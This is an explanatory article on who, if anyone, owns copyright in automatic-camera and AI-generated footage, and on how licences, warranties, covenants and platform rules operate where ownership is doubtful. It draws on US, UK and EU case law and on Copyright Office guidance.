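# Licensing and platform rules for footage that may have no copyright, and their effects on media companies

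## What does a licence give you if the footage may have no copyright?

Machine-generated media is footage with no obvious human author. It includes automatic-camera footage, which a doorbell, security, dashboard or body-worn camera records with no operator at the moment of recording, and generated video, which an AI model produces from a written instruction (a prompt) or other input. Copyright law developed around human creators, and courts and copyright offices have not fully settled who owns such footage, or whether anyone does. The underlying legal issue is copyrightability, meaning whether copyright protects a given work at all. News agencies, studios and online platforms nonetheless license this footage, claim it and earn money from it every day under contracts and company policies.

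### Two clips

On 25 July 2024 a doorbell camera recorded a meteorite hitting the front path of a house in Prince Edward Island, Canada. The residents, Laura Kelly and Joe Velaidum, had left for a walk about two minutes earlier, according to Live Science's *Doorbell camera captures 1st-ever video of the sound and sight*. The rock appears in only a couple of frames. Chris Herd, the geologist who identified it, believes this was the first recording of a meteorite's fall with both picture and sound, according to the University of Alberta's *Sound and video of meteorite impact recorded together for the first time* (2025). Somebody had put the camera there, but nobody chose the moment it recorded or was watching at the time.

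Clips like this are now common. Security cameras, dashcams and smart doorbells all recorded a fireball crossing the American Midwest in February 2026 (Wood, 2026, *Watch a bright fireball blaze a 48-mile path over the Midwest US*). The credit lines on such footage vary. The university thanks Laura Kelly for the meteorite video. FOX 7 Austin's *Doorbell camera captures meteor streaking across North Texas sky* credits its clip to the householder "via Storyful", an agency that supplies such video to newsrooms. 2 News' *Suspected Meteor Cleveland* (2026) labels an Ohio school district's surveillance image "Uncredited" beside the district's name. These credits show who supplied the file, but not whether the supplier owned any copyright in it.

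In February 2026, the filmmaker Ruairí Robinson posted a fifteen-second generated clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on top of a building. Kotaku reported that he said it came from "a 2 line prompt" in Seedance 2.0, a video model from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The model had launched the same week, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hollywood shaken by Brad Pitt-Tom Cruise fight video made with Chinese AI*. Others soon disputed Robinson's claim. Pajiba, an entertainment site, reported that Seedance's own website carried green-screen footage of two stuntmen performing the same choreography. This suggests that people filmed the stunt from several angles, generated a clip for each angle and stitched the results together.

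The dispute matters because US copyright protects only expression that originates with a human being (the human authorship requirement). The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026) sets out the US Copyright Office's view that a prompt alone does not make the user an author, and adds that the status of many AI-generated works "remains unsettled". The copyright status of the fifteen-second clip could therefore depend on whether a two-line prompt or a filmed stunt went into it, and a buyer cannot tell which by watching it.

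### A right against the world and a promise between two parties

A copyright owner has exclusive rights to copy, adapt, distribute and show the work, and these rights are enforceable against everyone. Material that no copyright protects is in the public domain, and anyone may use it. A work may be in the public domain because its copyright has expired or because it never qualified for one. YouTube warns uploaders on its help pages that no official list of public-domain works exists, so a broadcaster can't look up whether the meteorite clip is in the public domain.

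A licence is permission to use something, usually with conditions and a price. A licence for an ordinary feature film is valuable because the law forbids copying the film without one. If the film had no copyright, the buyer would be paying for permission to do what anyone may already do.

An assignment goes further than a licence because it transfers whatever rights the giver holds, but the giver may hold none. AI companies often claim the rights in their models' outputs or grant them to users in their terms of service. Luminate's *Who Owns the Rights to AI Derivatives From Licensing Deals?* (2026) says the companies are unlikely to have any such rights. A user who accepts such a grant may therefore gain no rights.

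A licence can be enforceable as a contract even if the material it covers has no copyright, as a US case about telephone listings shows. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 telephone directories into a database. It sold the discs to the public for about $150 and charged businesses more. To keep the two prices apart, it put a licence in every consumer box that allowed only non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a consumer copy, ignored the licence, and resold the listings online for less than ProCD's commercial price. In *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*, Easterbrook (1996), writing for the federal appeals court, assumed that the database had no copyright but still ruled for ProCD. The program showed the licence on screen and would not run until the user accepted it, so Zeidenberg had agreed to the terms.

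Easterbrook wrote that "a copyright is a right against the world," whereas contracts generally affect only the people who make them. The licence would not bind someone who found one of the discs in the street.

US federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright, and this was one of the grounds on which the lower court had thrown out ProCD's licence. Easterbrook upheld the licence, reasoning that a promise binding one customer is not equivalent to a right that binds everybody. Critics replied that the licence still took away from every customer a freedom to copy that copyright law had deliberately left open. That is a fair complaint when every customer has to accept the same terms, but the licence still does not help the seller against people who never became customers.

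ProCD still relied partly on copyright. Zeidenberg ran his resale business through a company, which might have argued that it had never agreed to the licence, but he did not try that argument. ProCD held copyright in the search program on the disc, and without the licence the company would have had trouble explaining why it had copied the program onto its own machine. A householder selling a doorbell clip has no copyrighted program to rely on.

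### What the buyer still gets

A broadcaster that pays the household for the meteorite clip may still get something for its money, even if a court would say that nobody owns copyright in it.

First, a licence gives the broadcaster the file. The household controls the recording and need not show it to anyone, so it can charge for access, just as ProCD charged for unprotected listings. Owning a copy is different from owning the copyright. Techdirt's *Can You License A Video You Don't Hold The Copyright Over?* discusses a camera that fell out of a skydiving plane into a pig pen and kept filming. The landowner found it eight months later, put the video on YouTube and directed licensing enquiries to Jukin Media, a company that sells viral clips. Techdirt argued that the finder plainly had no copyright, that perhaps nobody did, and that Jukin therefore had nothing to license. That seems right about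 copyright, but before the video went online the finder had the only copy to sell. Access is worth most before publication and very little afterwards, except to a buyer who wants the file in its original quality.

A licence also gives you the licensor's promise not to sue. A Techdirt reader, though not an authority, usefully compared a licence to a quitclaim deed, in which a person gives up any claim to a piece of land without promising to have one. This promise can be worth paying for even when the copyright claim is doubtful, because a lawsuit costs money even if you win.

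A current dispute in California shows what a promise not to sue is for. It concerns a still image, but the same reasoning applies to video. A young Indonesian man used an AI image generator and seven prompts to make Tung Tung Tung Sahur, a wooden drum with a face and legs. Mementum Labs, the French company that represents him, proposed a licence to the makers of the game Steal a Brainrot. They sued instead, arguing that Mementum's "claimed rights do not exist", as WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) recounts. Epic Games, by contrast, put the character into Fortnite under a licence. In June 2026 Mementum asked the court to dismiss the copyright dispute. It had already given Spyder Games, one of the companies behind Steal a Brainrot, a covenant not to sue (a formal promise of this kind) over specified uses of its characters, according to GamesBeat's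 *The battle over Tung Tung Tung Sahur* (2026).

Mementum's lawyer insists that the company has a US copyright, and Mementum is still pressing a trademark claim, so going to court has not freed Spyder from every claim. Still, Spyder got much of what a licensee pays for without paying a licence fee. The price of a promise not to sue seems to depend at least as much on how much the buyer fears a lawsuit as on whether the seller would win one. The promise also binds only the person who gives it, so if the true owner turns out to be someone else, that owner can still sue.

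A warranty deals with some of that risk. It is a statement in the contract that the seller is legally responsible for if it turns out to be false. A seller of footage might warrant that the recording is genuine, that it came from the seller's own camera, and that no one else has already bought it exclusively. For a newsroom, the guarantee of genuineness may well matter more than the copyright. If no copyright exists, the warranty a buyer would think of first, that the seller owns the copyright, was false from the start, and the buyer has a claim against the seller but still no copyright.

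An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses if a legal claim arises. It can be valuable even for a clip that nobody owns, because footage with no copyright of its own can still infringe someone else's. The Congressional Research Service explains that an AI output may infringe if the program copied a protected work and produced something substantially similar to it. Disney and Universal are suing the image generator Midjourney over pictures of their characters. The Cruise and Pitt clip carries a further risk because it uses the faces of two living actors, whose rights in their own likeness do not depend on who owns the video. Another Techdirt reader called licences of this sort insurance against lawsuits. That is roughly true of an indemnity, but a householder with a doorbell camera, unlike an insurer, does not have to keep reserves to cover claims.

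Lastly, the licence gives the broadcaster dated evidence that it asked who controlled the clip and paid that person. This will not defeat a true owner's claim, because copying without the owner's permission generally infringes even when done in good faith. It may reduce the damages, though, and an insurer or a distributor can keep it on file.

### What the buyer does not get

A contract with the household does not give the broadcaster the power to stop strangers from copying the footage. If the household agrees to sell the clip to nobody else and a rival channel copies it from the evening bulletin, the agreement does not bind the rival, which never signed it. Brinsa (2026) makes the same point in *AI Copyright Is Three Problems and Your Contract Covers One*, using an advertising campaign built on an illustration that an AI model largely made. The client has paid the agency extra for exclusive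 rights, but when a competitor copies the picture, the exclusivity clause "binds exactly one party: the agency". The exclusive buyer has bought a head start, which can be worth a great deal for news but may last only until the first broadcast. The broadcaster does keep copyright in what its own staff added, such as the narration. In some countries a related right may reach further, because the law grants it for making a recording or broadcast, regardless of creative authorship.

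People now comment under popular AI videos that they will copy the work because it has no copyright. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, finds this overconfident. He points out that many of the characters in these videos were first made by traditional methods and only animated with AI, so he would bet that they meet the requirements for copyright. If he is right, someone who copies such a video without paying faces the same uncertainty about its copyright as someone who pays for a licence.

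### Private ordering

Lawyers use the term private ordering for rules that people make through contracts and company policies instead of through legislatures or courts. Michael Jury, who teaches AI and intellectual property law at the University of Southern California, told Luminate that for control of AI derivatives (new works that a model makes from existing ones) "contracts usually matter more than copyright law". He said this was because copyright law is uncertain, varies by country and is hard to enforce at scale. His argument is convincing for the companies that sign the contracts but less so for everyone else, and the lawyers Luminate interviewed named enforcement as the next big open question.

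Platform rules can reach people who are not party to a household's licence, because anyone who uploads a video has accepted the platform's terms. YouTube says it does not decide who owns a copyright, but its Content ID system compares uploads with files supplied by companies that claim rights, and on a match it can block a video or redirect its advertising revenue. In practice, this gives the company that supplied the file something close to an exclusive right, even though it may have none in law. It is unclear whether the industry's reliance on contracts and platform rules, in place of a clear legal status, will help settle who owns such footage or make it easier to leave the question open.

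## Does anyone own the copyright in footage from an automatic camera?

Nobody seems to have gone to court over who owns a doorbell clip. LoMonte and Reed (2025), in *Does the Name “Naruto” Ring a Bell?*, a Mississippi Law Journal article, found no such case. Any answer for the United States therefore has to rely on rulings about other pictures.

In 1882, the New York photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and a printing company made 85,000 copies without his permission. When Sarony sued, the company argued that a photograph has no author because the camera merely transfers to a plate whatever is in front of it. The Supreme Court upheld his copyright in 1884 in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* because, before the exposure, he had posed Wilde, arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

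The justices did not extend this to every photograph. They said the company's argument might hold for ordinary photographs, but wrote, "On the question as thus stated we decide nothing." LoMonte and Reed find that later judges almost always treat photographs as protected. *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urges judges to examine photographs more closely by tracing each creative choice to something visible in the picture.

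In *Feist*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that copyright protects a work only if it originates with its author and shows at least a "creative spark". (This is why ProCD's listings had no copyright.) Nearly all photographs pass that test, but footage from a security camera may not.

### What is left to choose

A federal court in New York listed choices that can make a photograph original, including the subject, angle, lighting, camera, lens, and exact moment. Few of these choices went into the meteorite clip. Nobody chose a falling rock as the subject or arranged the light on the path, and the manufacturer chose the lens.

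With an automatic camera, it probably matters most that no one chooses the moment, because timing can be enough to give a plain news picture copyright protection. When an amateur photographed police arresting a terrorism suspect in New York, a court found enough creativity in his recognising the event as news and timing the shot. Laura Kelly and Joe Velaidum were out on a walk when the meteorite landed, so neither of them chose the moment to record.

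The household chose where to put the camera and perhaps how to set it. The owner of an Amazon Ring doorbell can choose zones and hours in which the camera ignores movement, and how much movement starts a recording. These choices determine the kind of event recorded, such as anything large enough crossing the path, but leave the particular event to chance.

LoMonte and Reed doubt that the camera's position would count as a creative choice either. They argue that the device and its mounting allow only a few ways to aim it, and that homeowners aim it for safety, not art. The point about motive is weak, since a federal appeals court protected photographs of vodka bottles that were taken to sell vodka. The lack of options is a better argument, because if the only sensible place for a doorbell is beside the door, facing outwards, putting it there expresses very little. A wildlife camera strapped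 to a tree leaves much more room for choice, so the answer may differ between automatic cameras.

### The person who put the camera up

Some lawyers, such as Himmelrich in *Placing Camera Could Support Copyright Ownership*, think that whoever places a camera should usually count as the footage's author, even if that person is nowhere near when it records. He argues that placing a camera means choosing an angle and considering the light, which are artistic decisions, however subtle.

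He also points out that if the householder hired someone to install the camera, the installer may own the footage. An electrician could then hold the copyright in the meteorite clip, and a broadcaster that paid the household would have paid the wrong person. There could also be several owners. IP Tech Knowledgy's *Ownership of Videos Taken with Remote Cameras* treats anyone on site who placed or adjusted the camera as a co-owner, even the person it was filming. In both cases, the advice is for everyone involved to sign a written agreement.

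The closest thing to a ruling on camera placement comes from the litigation over Netflix's *Tiger King*. Timothy Sepi, a former zoo employee, put a video camera on a tripod at a funeral, pressed record, and pressed stop when the funeral ended. The series used 66 seconds of the video. According to the trial court's opinion, *Whyte Monkee Productions LLC et al v. Netflix INC* (2022), the defence argued that the video lacked originality. The trial court and the appeals court both rejected that argument, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Warhols, Tigers and Monkees, Oh My!* (2024).

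Their agreement counts for less than it did in 2024. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion and reheard part of the case, as the law firm Finnegan explains. Ball and Cox-Parra report in *Tenth Circuit Roars* that the court decided for Netflix on 30 April 2026 on the basis of fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without a licence.

Sepi also made more choices than a doorbell's owner, who chooses only where to put the camera. He chose the funeral, found a spot from which he could record the speakers, and decided when to start and stop. A court that found the choice of position enough for copyright would probably give the doorbell clip narrow protection. The IPKat's *Copyright in photographs* describes the British form of that rule, under which only close copies infringe a work of low creativity. That limit would hardly matter to the household, because a broadcaster that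 reuses a clip copies it exactly.

### The owner or the maker of the camera

The manufacturer has the weakest claim. LoMonte and Reed compare a doorbell company to the maker of an ordinary camera, which has no rights in the pictures its customers take. The big doorbell companies' terms also leave any rights with the user.

Owning a camera may not be enough to own the copyright in what it records. In the Oscar Wilde case, the justices discussed *Nottage v. Jackson*, an English case of 1883 about a group portrait of the Australian cricketers. The proprietors of a London photographic business had arranged the picture, sent an employee to take it, and kept the negative. The English judges held that the employee was the author because he was the "effective cause" of the picture.

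Modern US law would reverse that result, because an employer owns what its employees create as part of their jobs. For this reason, Sepi had no copyright in seven other videos that he filmed while working for the zoo. A shop whose own staff install its security cameras can therefore claim whatever rights their work creates, but only because it employs them, not because it owns the cameras.

One lawsuit did raise the question of who owns surveillance video. The Western District of Oklahoma's *Southwest Casino and Hotel Corp. v. Flyingman* (2008) sets out the allegations of Southwest Casino, which had managed two casinos in Oklahoma for the Cheyenne and Arapaho Tribes. Doris Thunderbull, a surveillance employee, copied footage of elected tribal officials cashing cheques the company had issued. She lost her job, and the tribes' governor, Darrell Flyingman, then hired her. The footage ended up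 on YouTube, and Flyingman admitted distributing it. The company sued both of them for copyright infringement, among other things.

The federal judge paused the case so that a tribal court could decide who owned the footage. Clare (2008) reported the result to the federal court in *Notice of Filing Judgment from Tribal Court*. The tribal judge held that the tribes owned all data generated by their casino computers, including surveillance images, from the moment of its creation. He also wrote that intellectual property was not before him, so his ruling did not settle who, if anyone, held the copyright.

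Armed with this judgment, the defendants asked the federal court to throw out the copyright claim. Clare's *Motion to Lift Stay/Motion for Summary Judgment/Motion to Dismiss* (2008) made three arguments:

- The video had no creative spark, because the camera simply recorded everything in front of the cashier's window and nobody decided what to record, when or how.
- If there was an author, it was the tribes, whose equipment had made and stored the images.
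- The company had never registered a copyright, which US law required before it could sue.

The argument about creativity is the strongest of the three on whether the footage can be copyrighted. The claim that the tribes were the author relies on their owning the machine, which *Nottage* suggests is not enough, and the missing registration has no bearing on whether a copyright existed.

The casino company then tried to withdraw its claim while keeping the right to sue again. According to Turtle Talk's *Copyright Infringement and RICO Case against Cheyenne-Arapaho Tribes*, the federal court refused and said it would rule on the defendants' motion. No ruling on creativity appears to have followed. Vondran (2024), in *Copyright Law and BodyCam Video*, writes that the dispute ended with that issue undecided, and repeats an explanation that the tribal court had already given the footage to the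 tribes. That can't fully explain the outcome, because the tribal judge had expressly left out intellectual property. *Southwest Casino* is a useful source of arguments, but it did not establish that surveillance video has no copyright.

### Footage with no author

People who argue that nobody owns such footage most often cite a case about photographs taken by a monkey. In 2011, a crested macaque on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi took several pictures of itself with a camera belonging to the wildlife photographer David Slater. Slater published them in a book that named him and his company as copyright owners. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an animal rights group, sued him on behalf of the macaque, which it called Naruto, claiming that the macaque was the author.

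In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit ruled against the monkey. Its precedent required it to accept that animals can bring some cases in federal court, but it held that they can't sue under the Copyright Act because Congress had not plainly said they could. The judges also noted that the Act provides for an author's widow, widower and children, words that make sense only for people.

The court decided nothing else about copyright. It left open whether Slater owned the pictures, whether they were in the public domain, and how much a person must do to own the copyright when something else presses the shutter. The court, which at that stage had to accept the complaint's allegations, described a camera left unattended, but Slater has said he held one leg of the tripod while the macaques worked the shutter. Although no court had decided whether he had a copyright, he and PETA settled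 before the ruling, and he agreed to give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities protecting the macaques' habitat.

The US Copyright Office has gone further than the court. Its manual has listed a photograph taken by a monkey as an example of a work it will not register. The manual also rules out works that a machine produces automatically "without any creative input or intervention from a human author". That wording would clearly exclude footage from a camera that nobody had aimed, but whether it excludes doorbell footage depends on whether aiming the camera is creative input. The Office's view matters because American claimants must apply to register a work before suing, although they may still sue if the Office refuses.

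A less famous but more useful precedent involves David Stebbins, a video-game streamer who sued people for reposting a livestream he had broadcast by accident. He argued that his facial expressions were creative, and that he must have pressed a key without noticing. In 2022 a federal court in California dismissed the claim, reasoning that he had not been trying to create anything and that the recording seemed to result from a mechanical error. LoMonte and Reed expect courts to reason the same way about doorbell cameras. The comparison is limited, however, because Stebbins did not mean to record at all, whereas householders buy doorbell cameras to record, even if they don't intend any particular recording.

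They also reject the idea that whoever sets off the sensor is a co-author. US law requires joint authors to intend to combine their contributions, and a courier delivering a parcel has no such intention. If setting off the sensor were enough, a thief could claim a share of the income from a video of the theft.

LoMonte and Reed conclude that a raw doorbell clip probably has no copyright. They would treat some footage differently:

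- A resident who opens the live view and records something on purpose has probably done enough to be its author.
- So has a family that poses in front of the doorbell, much as it would for a camera on a timer.
- Captions, music or a voice-over may be protected, but anyone can strip them away and reuse the raw clip underneath.

Their policy argument is that copyright exists to encourage people to create things, and nobody needs that encouragement to install a security camera. But people would also take holiday snaps without copyright, and courts protect those. LoMonte is a senior counsel at CNN, and news channels would gain from a rule that made such clips free. Still, their reading of the cases seems the most likely one for an unedited clip that a sensor started. The funeral video suggests that a court might find copyright with only a little more human involvement.

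### Police body cameras

Body-worn cameras are harder to classify because a person carries the camera to the scene. Vondran thinks deciding what to follow might involve some creativity, but doubts that unedited footage is a work of authorship and knows of no case or registration that settles the question. The closest comparison in LoMonte and Reed is a skier wearing a helmet camera. They think the Copyright Office would accept the skier as an author, even though the skier has little control over the framing. A police officer has about as much control but, unlike the skier, is not setting out to make a video.

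Even if body-camera footage is creative enough for copyright, whether anyone owns that copyright depends on who employs the officer. US law denies copyright to works that federal employees make as part of their duties, so FBI footage is in the public domain in the United States. State and local governments can hold copyright unless their own law gives it up, and Vondran notes that those laws vary widely.

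Some states also require police to release recordings, but a right to a copy does not necessarily include a right to broadcast it. Vondran reports that California requires release within 45 days, but is too quick to take this as a sign that the footage has no copyright.

### Why the same clip may be free in New York and protected in London

These arguments about creativity may not matter in Britain. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 requires literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works to be original, but not films. It defines a film as a recording, on any medium, from which a moving image can be produced. A few seconds of doorbell footage qualify just as a feature film does, provided they are not copied from an earlier film.

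The Act treats a film's producer and its principal director as its authors, and the producer is the person who undertakes the arrangements necessary for making the film. Buying the doorbell, fixing it to the wall, connecting it and paying for storage are the sort of arrangements that count in Britain, though they would not make anyone an author in the United States. The household is therefore the obvious producer of the meteorite clip. The company that stores the recordings could argue that it made the arrangements, but it does much the same for every customer and decides nothing about any one camera. A clip with no director, scriptwriter or composer is protected for 50 years from the end of the year it was made, so British protection for this one would last until the end of 2074.

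British law calls this right copyright, though it works like a related right. The European Union keeps the two separate. Its directives give the producer of a film's first recording exclusive rights, including the rights to copy it and make it available online. The directive on the length of protection defines "film" to include moving images with or without sound, and generally protects the producer's rights for 50 years. Germany's copyright statute expressly protects moving images that are not creative enough to be cinematographic works.

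The right covers only the recording. If a neighbour's camera had also caught the meteorite, the neighbour would own that recording and the household could not object to its use.

The British rule also creates an odd difference between photographs and video. A photograph must be original, and The IPKat lists the usual sources of originality, such as the angle, the lighting and the arrangement of the scene. A wildlife camera may therefore take stills that have no copyright, while the same camera set to video produces a protected film. If the macaque had started a video on Slater's camera, a British court would probably have asked only who had arranged for the filming, and Slater could have made a good case that he had. Some EU countries, including Germany, reduce the difference by protecting uncreative photographs as well.

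The clip can have a different status in each country because courts generally apply the copyright law of the place where the copying happens. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, requires its members to protect one another's authors, but not recordings with no author. The United States therefore does not have to offer an equivalent of the British right in films. It would also struggle to add one through copyright, because in *Feist* the Supreme Court treated originality as a constitutional requirement.

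The treaty gap also affects Canadians who want protection in Europe. Britain extends its film copyright to makers from most other countries, so Kelly and Velaidum could probably rely on it. But Germany generally gives its producer's right to makers from outside Europe only if the film is released in Germany first or within 30 days of its release elsewhere.

A network that wanted to show the meteorite clip in New York could argue that the clip has no author and belongs to nobody. To show it in London, the network would need the household's permission, unless an exception applied, such as the one for reporting current events.

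## Who owns the copyright in video made by an AI model?

In the United States, nobody currently owns the copyright in a clip made from a text prompt alone, although a person can own the copyright in much of a film built from such clips. A video model computes each frame from random noise, guided by its training and the user's instructions. The user has usually made more choices than the owner of a doorbell camera, which records whatever passes in front of it, so the dispute is about whether copyright protects the kind of choices the user makes.

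### Settled: a machine cannot be the author

In 2018 Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his own AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author, and told the US Copyright Office that an algorithm had made the picture autonomously. The Office refused because no human had contributed anything creative. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. (Shira Perlmutter was the head of the Copyright Office.)

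The judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, as the Ninth Circuit had done with the macaque. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, which makes no sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). That left the ruling in place without endorsing it, but no American court is known to have disagreed with it.

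*Thaler* is a narrow ruling that leaves open how much a person must do to become the author of something made with AI. Thaler had insisted that no human did the creative work. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and run the machine, but the judges held that he had raised this too late and did not consider it.

AI companies don't have a strong claim to the copyright either. US law can treat a company as the author of its employees' creative work, but the engineers who build a video model don't choose what happens in any particular clip.

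### Not settled: how much a person has to do

After receiving more than 10,000 public comments on AI, the U.S. Copyright Office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* in January 2025. It concluded that existing law could deal with copyright in AI output, that each case depends on its facts, and that with current technology prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be an author. Courts give weight to the Office's views but don't have to adopt them.

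The U.S. Copyright Office starts from the rule that copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, and it treats a prompt as instructions that convey ideas. Its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) gives the example of a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user will get a poem that mentions copyright and sounds like Shakespeare, but the system determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure.

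The Office said that users don't control how the system turns a prompt into an output, even if a longer prompt contains a lot of their own expression. It pointed to the gaps between what people ask for and what they get, and to systems that rewrite the prompt before acting on it. It also didn't accept that repeatedly revising a prompt helps, which it described as "re-rolling" the dice, because the user still ends up accepting one of the system's interpretations.

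The Office acknowledged that future systems might give users so much control that the machine's part became mechanical. Its conclusion about prompts therefore depends partly on the technology of early 2025 and could become outdated without any change in the law.

The Office also accepted that a person can own parts of a work made with AI. If someone feeds a drawing into a model and the drawing is still recognisable in the output, the copyright in the drawing covers that part of the output. A person can also own the copyright in a creative selection and arrangement of generated material, or in creative alterations to it. The copyright does not extend to the generated material itself in any of these cases.

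In *Understanding the copyrightability of AI*, the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2025) considers the Office's view of prompts too sweeping. He notes that copyright can protect an original combination of ideas, and that a person can infringe a novel by taking its plot, characters and sequence without copying a sentence. If a prompt sets out a plot in that much detail and the output follows it, he argues, the output contains something the user created. He adds that copyright need not cover every part of a work, so unrequested details are weak evidence against the user's copyright in the rest.

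Sookman's argument about plot is convincing for a long prompt that reads like a film treatment, and the Office's rule about recognisable human material seems to support the same conclusion. But copyright would then protect only the story, and a clip's value often lies in how it looks. Sookman concedes that such protection would be thin. A person who wrote the story of a generated fight scene might be able to stop a remake but still have no right in the lighting, the faces or the camera movement.

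### The case of the 624 prompts

A lawsuit in Colorado, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, tests the Office's position. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney in 2022 to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at a state fair. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four images each time. He picked one, had Midjourney produce four variations on it, and chose his favourite. He then removed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with another AI program.

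Allen's application to register the picture named him as its only author and did not mention AI. The Office learned that he had used AI from press coverage. Its examiner agreed that his edits had added some creative authorship, and offered to consider registering them if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. Allen wanted to register the whole picture. The Office refused, and he sued in September 2024.

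Allen argues that copyright law requires little creativity and that he supplied enough by choosing the scene, tone, colours and composition, then refining them hundreds of times. He compares Midjourney to a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Photographers also use a machine, and Sarony owned the copyright in his portrait of Oscar Wilde. Allen also says that luck has never ruled out copyright. An American appeals court once suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could claim the resulting variation as his own.

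In its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office argues that effort is irrelevant, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist* that hard work does not earn a copyright. It compares Allen to a collector who does not become the painter by commissioning a painting, rejecting several attempts and accepting one. Courts have treated human commissions the same way. They have ruled that neither a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do nor a builder who gave an architect a thumbnail sketch was an author of the resulting work. On the engraver, the government says that people may adopt their own accidents but not expression that came from someone or something else.

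Midjourney produced twelve pictures of green owl-shaped jugs from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", all different in shape, shade and eye colour. The company warned users in its instructions that "anything you leave out will be randomized", and that asking for a party with no cake would probably produce a picture with one.

The owl jugs show that a three-word prompt controls very little, and they barely test Allen's method. A better test would compare his final prompt with his final picture, but he refused to disclose his prompts, saying it would be like explaining a magic trick. That probably hurts his case, because he has to show that the Office was wrong. The government's argument that he could only accept or reject each whole image is less persuasive. The variations feature made new images from the one he had picked, so his choices affected the later images.

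The comparison with a commissioned painter is also incomplete. When a collector commissions a painting, the painter owns the copyright, but if Allen is only the collector, nobody owns the copyright in the picture. US law allows that, so this dispute, unlike the commissioning cases, isn't about which of two people did the creative work.

Allen's case was still pending in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. A ruling may also settle less than people hope. If Allen wins, the court would usually order the Copyright Office to reconsider his application, not to register the picture. If he loses, the decision will concern a 2022 tool. In its brief, the government says the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025 that let users edit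 an image step by step in plain English, as many video tools now do for footage.

The Office has been more open to claims from people who select and regenerate particular regions of an image, and believes some of these images will be original enough for copyright, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). After its report, it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image made with Invoke AI, as McKool Smith notes. That registration covers the selection and arrangement of the generated pieces, so it doesn't contradict the refusal of Allen's claim to a whole picture.

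### One short film, part by part

Suppose a director makes a three-minute film about a lighthouse keeper. She writes the script and draws the keeper. She gives a video model a prompt for each shot, adding the drawing when the keeper appears. She generates 200 clips, keeps 30 and edits them together. In one shot she repaints the sky by hand. She records the narration in her own voice, and a music model generates the score from a prompt.

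| Part of the film | Likely position in the US | What a stranger could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Script and narration text | She owns them | The basic idea, but not her words or detailed plot |
| The keeper | She owns the drawing, and so whatever remains recognisable of it on screen | Details that the model added, such as a coat she never drew |
| A shot of waves, from a text prompt alone | Nobody owns it | The whole shot |
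| Choice and order of the 30 clips | She probably owns the arrangement | Any unprotected shot, but not the sequence |
| The repainted sky | She owns her changes if they are creative enough | The shot as it was before she repainted it |
| The recording of her voice | She owns it | Nothing, unless an exception such as fair use applies |
| The score, from a text prompt alone | Nobody owns it | All of it |

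The film as a whole can still have a copyright. Movistar Plus+'s *AI COPYRIGHT VIP* (2025) quotes the Office's example of a film with AI-generated special effects or backgrounds, which qualifies even if the effects and backgrounds alone do not. A website that posts all three minutes therefore infringes the director's rights, but a television channel can use eight seconds of the AI-generated waves without infringing them, at least in the United States.

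The row on the choice and order of clips is based on a decision about *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book that Kristina Kashtanova wrote and illustrated with Midjourney images, using hundreds or thousands of prompts. In 2023 the Office decided that Kashtanova owned the copyright in the text and in the arrangement of the images and words, but not in the images themselves. Editing film involves at least as many decisions about order and emphasis, so a court would probably treat it the same way. It is harder to say which alterations qualify for copyright. Painting a storm into the sky should qualify, but removing one seagull probably would not.

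Under the same approach, copyright in Ruairí Robinson's clip of Cruise and Pitt depends on how it was made. If two lines of text produced it, it is like the shot of waves. If somebody filmed stuntmen and the model kept their movements and the camera angles, the clip may contain protected footage. That footage would belong to whoever filmed it or employed the crew, who may not be the person who posted the clip.

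### Registering the film

Copyright exists as soon as somebody creates a work, with or without registration. American law requires the owner to apply for registration before suing, and registering early has other advantages. If the owner registers within five years of publication, courts presume that the copyright is valid. An owner who registers before an infringement starts, or within three months of publication, can also claim legal costs and statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work. Without these awards, many small claims aren't worth bringing.

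An application to register copyright must disclose AI-generated material if there is an appreciable amount of it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), the transcript of a public webinar, says the amount is appreciable if the material would have been creative enough for copyright had a human made it. A generated forest behind a drawing of a car and a deer meets this test, so the applicant must exclude the forest from the claim. Using AI to sharpen the drawing, or to turn a green background blue, does not meet it.

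The lighthouse director would use the Office's Standard Application and name herself as author. She could claim the script, the drawing, the narration, the repainted sky, and the selection and arrangement of the clips. She would exclude the AI-generated video and music on the "Limitation of Claim" screen. A short general statement is enough, and the Office says it will never demand a spreadsheet of every use of AI.

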